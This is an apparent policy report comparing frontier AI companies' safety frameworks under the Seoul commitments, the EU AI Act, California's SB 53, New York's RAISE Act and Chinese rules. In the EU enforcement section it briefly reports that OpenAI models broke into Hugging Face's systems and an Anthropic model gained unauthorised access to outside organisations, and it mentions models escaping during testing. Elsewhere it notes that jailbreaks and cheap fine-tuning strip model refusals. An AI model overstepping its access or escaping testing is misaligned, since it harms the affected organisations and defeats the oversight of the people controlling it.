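| NVIDIA (joined 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By December 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | By December 2025 | No framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | A framework for AI that runs on devices | By December 2025 | No framework for severe risks |
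| Z.ai (signed as Zhipu) | None of its own | – | None by June 2026; staff helped write a joint framework, November 2026 |
| Mistral | None | – | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax (joined 2025) | None | – | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI (joined 2025) | None | – | None by December 2025 |
| Inflection AI, US | None | – | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | None | – | None by December 2025 |

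Of the six companies that had published no framework, all but Inflection are best known for open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have both released weights and published frameworks, but they have other sources of income. A promise to withhold weights is a bigger sacrifice for a company that built its reputation on releasing them.

### The signatories with no framework

#### Z.ai

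In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) marked Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, but its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same edition, recorded that no framework could be found. The first entry probably came from the company's own survey answers, as the entries for Anthropic and xAI did. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, resolved the conflict by listing Z.ai as a signatory without a published framework.

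Z.ai has since done some of what a framework would require by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given a public safety justification for such a delay. The framework that Z.ai employees helped Tse and colleagues write has release zones that resemble thresholds, but it is a proposal to all open-weight developers and doesn't commit Z.ai to a limit for its own next model.

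Lack of money is a poor explanation. CAISI notes that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a $7 billion valuation. Indifference is also a poor explanation, because Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it.

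#### Mistral

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index, with an F. In October 2026 it released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in two stages. It opened a preview on its own service on 6 October, and security companies, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. The Seoul signatories promised outside testing of this kind. However, on the first day, before it had the results, Mistral announced that it would release the weights at the end of the month. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported on 29 October that the weights had been released on schedule.

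Mistral also promotes the model's willingness to help with hacking tasks. It reports a score of 82% on a test of reproducing a software flaw and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders need this kind of help, but a framework would have required Mistral to state how much hacking ability would be too much for a model it can't recall.

Mistral's leadership seems unlikely to set such a limit voluntarily. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, dismissed the American safety debate as a cover for rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also calls for a framework, so legal pressure may lead it to adopt one even though its Seoul promise did not.

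#### The other four

It is unclear whether MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute has published anything since December 2025. Inflection and 01.AI had some grounds for saying they were not frontier developers. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and 01.AI stopped training very large models around the time it joined. MiniMax does not have that excuse, since it still competes with the other large Chinese developers.

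None of the six had to write a framework from scratch. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template, released in August, with ready wording and gaps for a company to fill in. METR has also written a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, and it offers to help companies directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading American developers, also makes its guidance public. Its *Publications* include a brief on setting thresholds, dated three days before the Paris summit.

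Judged by the five steps of uptake, the safety framework was published and usable. A company could copy the text in an afternoon, but it would then have to say publicly what would make it hold back a product.

### What the smaller frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the twelve frameworks down into nine elements. The table shows which of these elements appear in the four smallest publishers' frameworks.

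| Element | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards for released models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | Yes | No | No | No |
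| A timetable for testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oversight of the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A promise to update the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

All four companies adopted safeguards, oversight and updates, the three elements that every larger company also has. Companies can describe these in general terms without giving anything up. The four differ on the elements that could stop a product. Only G42 promises to test for a model's full ability, which would mean, for example, giving the model tools and several attempts instead of recording its first refusal. Without such tests, a company could set a sensible threshold and never notice that a model had crossed it.

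Larger companies' frameworks have gaps too. Amazon's has eight of the elements, xAI's six and NVIDIA's five. METR checked only whether each element was present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the quality of all twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%.

#### What they borrowed and what they changed

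G42 stayed closest to the leading labs. Its biological threshold concerns a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon. Anthropic's refers to people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's to novices. G42 also noted the risk from specialised biological design tools. But it monitors only biology and hacking, not AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all cover.

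Magic's policy covers automated AI research, hacking, biological weapons and models that copy themselves to other computers. These risks are relevant to a company that aims to build general AI by automating research and programming. But Magic described its danger levels as illustrative and promised to develop the detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model.

Naver named two broad risks, loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. It has no capability thresholds, but that alone doesn't break the Seoul commitments, which also let a company define thresholds by estimated risk or by where it uses a model.

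The signatories had agreed to write about severe risks from frontier models and about when they would stop. Cohere's framework departed furthest from this. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are serious harms but ones that a seller of business software already faces. Cohere met the deadline, but its framework has no thresholds or conditions for halting.

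#### Whether outside help mattered

G42 scored as high as Anthropic on METR's list, although it is far smaller and less well known for safety work. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in a talk for FAR.AI that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). SaferAI also rates companies' frameworks, so it knew what evaluators look for.

The help probably explains why G42's document is so complete, but it explains less about why G42 wanted one. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024 under an agreement that required high standards of safety and security, and G42 needed American chips and American trust. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, published no such document. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of expert help from that of a strong commercial reason to ask for it.

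Campos also describes larger companies as cherry-picking. Some cover persuasion and some don't, and no company leads on every point. A small company that copies one leader therefore copies its gaps too, so METR's comparison of all twelve frameworks is a better starting point.

### The promise to hold back a model

According to METR's December 2025 comparison, only six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had frameworks with capability thresholds, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. The other frameworks lacked at least one of these, and eight signatories had no framework for severe risks.

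The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger level. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute's reviewers wanted Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. The institute did not grade Microsoft or G42.

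The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, so a change is not in itself a breach. But a pledge to stop only if others stop is much weaker than the original pledge, which had no such condition. It also makes the leaders' caution depend partly on their least careful competitor. Smaller companies that copied the older clause may now have stricter written policies than the companies they copied.

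### The earlier promise to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect unreleased weights, label AI-generated images and report what their models can do. Ten of these companies later signed the Seoul commitments, so the two sets of promises can be compared.

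Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Companies scored 53% on average.

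The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% with none below 66%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%. (Their individual scores printed in the paper average about 39%, but the difference doesn't affect the result.) The table lists the White House scores of the ten companies that signed both promises alongside METR's count of elements a year later.

| Company | Forum member | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework elements, December 2025 |
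|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 9 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 9 |
| Google | Yes | 77% | 9 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 9 |
| IBM | No | 53% | No framework for severe risks |
| NVIDIA | No | 50% | 5 |
| Cohere | No | 43% | 4 |
| Inflection AI | No | 37% | None |

Different people judged the two promises by different methods, but the companies ranked in nearly the same order on both. All six Forum members published a Seoul framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories.

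#### Does membership spread good practice?

One explanation is that companies learn from each other inside the Forum. Members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and in February 2026 the Forum reported that they had done so. The Forum also writes guidance to help members carry out their commitments. Amazon and Meta, which joined only in May 2024, scored lowest of the six, as one would expect if companies' practices improved the longer they were members.

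The other explanation is that the companies that join were already careful. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month they signed the White House commitments. They admitted only companies that built frontier models and could show a strong commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta already outscored every non-member when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, though they had been members for only seven months, a short time in which to set up teams, reward schemes for finding flaws, and public reporting.

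Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed that September. They suspect that the early group's existing practices already fitted the commitments, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. But the early group consisted of the six Forum members plus Inflection, so early signing is hard to separate from Forum membership. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September group's average.

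Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, mostly because they were in the Forum. That is worth 3.3 percentage points out of a gap of about 34. Some questions also suited the members better. Salesforce, Palantir and Scale AI largely don't build frontier models, so the commitment to guard unreleased weights hardly applies to them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, though a zero could also mean that a company did the work and published nothing about it.

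The gap probably has more to do with which companies joined the Forum than with what they learned there. Its members already had the strongest models, the most public attention and the largest safety teams, and its guidance is free to everyone else. If the guidance mattered most, more outsiders should have produced complete frameworks. G42, the one outsider that did, had help writing it. Money alone doesn't explain the gap either, because Apple had the lowest score, 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the evidence closed.

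A better test would compare one company's practice before and after it joined. Wang and colleagues looked at only one point in time, so their study can't make that comparison.

### The Chinese pledge

Only one Chinese company, Z.ai, signed in Seoul in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives its text and the signatories, which include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both pledges, the latter two having joined the Seoul one after May 2024. Moonshot and Xiaomi signed neither.

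The 17 Chinese firms promised to set up safety teams with a named leader, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data and infrastructure, disclose what models can and can't do, and fund safety research. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the wording so close to the Seoul text in places that the Chinese drafters had probably drawn on it. The firms also promised to take appropriate safety measures when releasing open-source models, which the Seoul commitments don't mention.

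The Chinese pledge omits the central part of the Seoul commitments. It contains no thresholds for severe risks, no deadline for a published framework and no promise to withhold a model, so a company could keep the whole pledge and still release a model that is very good at hacking. It asks companies to define "realistic" risk baselines and, for large models, prioritizes testing reasoning and reliability in areas such as education, healthcare and finance. Singer suggests that Chinese officials wanted to encourage AI and saw red lines as too restrictive.

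The pledge is voluntary but has official backing. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised it, and CAICT, the ministry's think tank, announced it. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the same alliance came before binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

#### What the companies did afterwards

There is little evidence on whether the signatories followed through, and some of it is disputed. In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, CAICT and other institutes presented an expanded version that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. The Chinese security site Secrss (2025) reported that CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

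That October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) noted in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, and judged that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader replied below the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, which nobody had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the first pledge. Both accounts could be right, because a company can report on the Chinese promises without writing the framework that the Seoul commitments require.

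Later events suggest partial progress. CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models covered three signatories, and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of its August 2026 model. ByteDance set up its team for advanced AI risks 22 months after the pledge to establish safety teams, though it presumably already had people working on content and security.

The Russian security site SecurityLab reported in October 2026 that only nine of 857 Chinese model releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of those releases were probably small or specialised models, and some companies may have tested without publishing. Even so, the figure is low for an industry whose largest companies had promised to disclose risks publicly.

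Signing a pledge seems to be a weak predictor of which Chinese developers will act. Moonshot signed neither pledge but removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while MiniMax signed both and had published no framework by the end of 2025.

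## Legal duties compared with voluntary publication

A company can drop a voluntary pledge with few consequences, but it can lose money or access to a market if it breaks a law. Since 2023, China, the European Union, California and New York have adopted binding rules for developers of AI models. Where officials enforce these rules, developers have mostly complied, but few have done much more than the rules require. Many of the least careful developers fall outside the Western laws.

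Those Western laws cover models based on training compute, the number of calculations it took to train a model. The thresholds range from 10^23 (1 followed by 23 zeros) to 10^26.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Open-weight models | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers with models above 10^25 on the EU market; lighter duties from 10^23 | Partly exempt below 10^25, not above it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
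| California's SB 53 | Developers with models above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million; lighter duties below that revenue | Not exempt | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Not exempt | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China | Covered only when someone runs them as such a service | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | August 2023 |

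### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, but open-weight developers are exempt if training used less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

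The Act doesn't specify how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The safety chapter resembles the company frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised, but it is more detailed and a regulator reads the resulting documents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the procedure. A developer defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and estimates when a model will pass the highest level reached so far. It then tests each new model, allows a safety margin for errors in the tests, and releases the model only if the remaining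 risk is acceptable. Developers must send the full framework to the EU's AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these rules, within five working days of completing it, and a report on each model before release. They must also give enough outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, which for open-weight models are close to what an attacker would make.

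CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing, but noted that each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. Companies only have to publish summaries, and only when a model might be riskier than others already on the EU market.

#### Which models the threshold catches

A compute threshold suits developers that spend heavily, but followers are often good at spending little. A common estimate of pretraining compute is

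compute ≈ 6 × (parameters used for each token) × (tokens of training text)

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for any one token, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24. Both were among the best open-weight models of their time, and each used about a third of the compute that triggers the safety duties.

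Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large as K2. If Moonshot activated the same share of K3's parameters and trained it on the same amount of text, training would have taken about 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. More text or a lot of reinforcement learning would push it over. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but it is unclear whether the Commission has done so for any Chinese model.

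People who remove safeguards from someone else's model fall almost entirely outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if their modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Kimi K2, that would be about 10^24 calculations, while a few dozen examples can be enough to remove refusals. The thousands of modified models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face were therefore almost certainly exempt.

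#### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did NVIDIA. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can't cite the Code as evidence of compliance.

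Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promises signed the whole Code. Eight of the twenty had no framework for severe risks, and of these only IBM and Mistral signed. Mistral had still published no framework by June 2026, but it could have complied with the Code by giving one to the AI Office privately. The law may therefore have produced a document that a voluntary pledge didn't, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

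Meta objected to this particular code. It is one of about 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Zhang Ying (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu. The Chinese model developers did not sign that code either.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can demand documents, then test a model or have someone test it, then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, in German). It can fine companies for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access.

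The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules, and some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security. The Commission asked how these developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

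Cornelißen reports that most requests went to companies that weren't already talking informally to the AI Office. The Commission therefore first used its new powers mainly where a law should add most to voluntary cooperation. It didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether any Chinese developer received a request or replied.

Leading labs then drew most of the public attention. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent both companies information requests because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Euronews' original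 article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing, since much of the Act concerns models on the market.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies further questions. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had until then only asked questions and had not issued a fine or ordered a model withdrawn.

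An order to withdraw would also have much less effect on an open-weight model than on a closed one, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The law therefore has little effect on open-weight models unless it applies before release.

### California and New York

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, turns the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. A company above both thresholds must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and protection of unreleased weights. The company must also publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to a state agency within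 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

SB 53 holds companies to the limits they publish, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Before SB 53 this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but now the attorney general could take it to court. It is unclear whether the attorney general has brought any case under the law.

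The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so it covers Google, Meta, Amazon and probably xAI, which belongs to the same group as the social network X. Z.ai's revenue is far below the threshold, and Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek probably fall below it too. Even with enough revenue, the developer of a model like Kimi K2 would have needed more than 30 times as much compute to reach the 10^26 threshold. Companies above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about a new model and report incidents, but they don't need a framework.

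New York's RAISE Act originally went further and would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though it may already have led some developers to prepare.

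#### Attempts to override the states

Some politicians and companies want a single federal rule, or none, in place of state laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's law remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. It is unclear how far any court challenge has progressed.

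The administration's own alternative is another pledge. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment in September 2026 covering independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's chief executive drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing. The title of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) indicates that nobody outside the companies enforces it. Meta, which helped write this pledge, declined a code backed by a regulator. Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI. Their win probably makes a broad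 federal override harder to pass from January.

### What China requires and what it leaves to companies

China is the best place to test whether less careful developers respond to law, because the same labs there face strict rules on one kind of safety and almost none on another.

#### The mandatory part

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register the service and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. A technical standard, first issued in February 2024 and later made a national standard, sets the thresholds for passing. The company must drop any source of training text in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must then test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

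The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer. A company therefore can't pass by building a model that refuses everything.

The 31 risks include subversion, separatism, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and privacy violations. None of them is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer.

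Companies have complied with these rules on a large scale, and the Chinese internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Webster describes the rules on hosted services as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship, and notes that developers also build some political discipline into model weights. Officials and companies keep looking for gaps in that discipline. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations from Chinese, reports that CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

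#### The voluntary part

China's legal duties for AI developers are limited outside content regulation. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who advises on AI rules, says that China's frontier regulation doesn't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government. CAICT's safety tests cover hacking-related risks, but companies choose whether to register, and CAICT has kept most of the worst results anonymous.

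The labs' record here is poor. Few Chinese models have had a public risk assessment before launch, and none of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul promises had published a framework by the end of 2025. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The standard's 95% refusal mark comes from a different test, but comparing the two figures gives an idea of how differently a lab can treat two kinds of harmful request.

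*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own, and that they already find the rules burdensome. People close to the regulators defined safety mainly as security and control of information. Misuse for weapons got little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. These were informal conversations with people Graylin doesn't name, so they can't show how common this attitude is, but it matches what the labs publish.

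Several of the people Graylin met blamed the United States, arguing that limits on chip exports leave labs short of computing power and that these labs will then skimp on testing. A shortage could explain some missing tests. It doesn't explain the missing documents, which take no chips to write, or the absence of tests such as fine-tuning attacks, some of which cost only tens of dollars.

Triolo, writing in the same collection, was more hopeful. At the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and others presented increasingly serious work on testing frontier models. Triolo thinks they are together starting to do the job of a national safety institute, but found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has any legal power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model before release.

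#### Moves towards rules on open weights

Chinese officials began to discuss frontier risk more concretely in 2026. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe law professor Chen Bing's proposal for three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

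None of this was law by August. But Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Lab leaders told Graylin that month that they faced no pressure to close their weights. Graylin suggests that they may not have heard about the talks, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the restriction under discussion may have been narrower. In October the government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, and a week later Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro.

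Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, about five weeks after the report of that meeting, and Moonshot removed hacking data from its training. No law required either step. This could mean that Chinese labs do more than they have to, or that the two companies were trying to satisfy officials before a stricter rule arrived. The timing fits the second explanation, but Moonshot must have filtered its data well before the October proposal, and both companies also had Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview as an example. Labs that act because they expect a law are responding to regulation even before it passes, which complicates the test.

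### What changed around the deadlines

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, shortly after the voluntary Seoul deadline. Nine of them had appeared after the Seoul pledge, which carried no penalties. METR counted twelve again in December, and no new company had published one in between, although the EU's rules took effect in August. This suggests that legal duties did not prompt companies to write frameworks. However, the EU deadline had less chance to show an effect, because companies could file their frameworks privately and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for the first year.

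Some companies that already had frameworks improved them. xAI is the most interesting case because of its weak safety record. In February 2025 it published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but missed the deadline. It signed the EU Code's safety chapter at the end of July and published the revision on 20 August. Google updated its framework in September. In December, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document on how it would comply. At the end of July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the EU Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

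Over the same period, the leading labs loosened the part of their frameworks that could stop a product. Anthropic changed its pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The law allows this if the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, because they can now be fined for breaking their own promises.

The EU rule requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data gives a clearer result, since companies rarely did this voluntarily and compliance is easy to check. A year after the rule took effect, many labs had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv. As soon as the Commission had the power to demand answers, it wrote to the developers that had published nothing. If they now publish summaries, the threat of a fine will probably be a bigger reason than the duty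 itself.

Other factors also influenced companies. Mythos Preview and the summer's security incidents frightened governments and customers as well as companies. The laws cover the richest and most closely watched companies, which were already the most likely to publish. Legislators had based the laws on what leading labs were doing, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so compliance required little change from those labs. xAI's revision is the best sign that a legal deadline made a reluctant company act, but it is one case, and xAI had promised the revision anyway.

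### The arguments against mandates

#### Paperwork

Critics argue that a company can satisfy these laws by producing documents without changing its models. The evidence partly supports them, since a developer sets its own acceptable risk under the EU Code, and an SB 53 framework can be modest as long as the company follows it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding EU duties rest on companies' own declarations. Unlike the critics, the groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, and to use all of its powers.

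China's rules set a pass mark on a refusal test, which changes how a lab trains its models in a way that a duty to describe its tests doesn't. But a pass mark directs effort to whatever the test covers, and the regulator has to know in advance what to test for. A comparable Western rule might require open-weight developers to show how their models behave after being fine-tuned for harmful uses, which neither the EU Code nor SB 53 explicitly requires.

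Pledges can be empty too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised in November to build shutdown mechanisms, and that the French group CeSIA criticised the text as toothless. Mistral had released the weights of its largest model less than two weeks earlier, so it can shut down its own service but not the copies that others run.

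#### The burden on small firms

Writing a framework, arranging outside testing and keeping records for ten years cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. The EU's fines can also be proportionally larger for small companies, since the €15 million limit exceeds 3% of turnover when turnover is below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine would be 15% of turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and legislators have shown that they will make concessions. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, notes that the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

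The main reply is that the thresholds exempt small developers from the costly duties. But California's revenue test also exempts Z.ai, which had built one of the strongest open-weight hacking models, and would cover a richer company with a more careful record. Since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's income, a test based on what the model can do would cover developers like Z.ai, but someone would have to run that test before anybody knew whether the law applied.

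#### Driving releases elsewhere

Strict rules might also push developers to avoid a market. Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models withheld usage rights from companies and individuals based in the EU, because the models handle images as well as text. Meta had earlier blamed uncertainty about European data protection law for a similar decision, so the AI Act wasn't the only cause. CSET thinks companies are unlikely to train separate models to avoid the Act, since a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations costs too much to build twice.

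Another worry is that European customers will move to developers that ignore the rules. Zhang reports that European companies are turning to Chinese open-weight models, and that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software. Zhang attributes this shift to price and the fear of being cut off by Washington. In June the Trump administration had placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. One company, Lindy, reportedly cut its running costs by about 95% by moving from Claude to DeepSeek. Zhang doesn't name EU regulation as a cause, but it hasn't stopped the shift either. Zhang adds that a Chinese developer that signs up to European codes to win this business might run into Beijing's own restrictions on exporting advanced weights.

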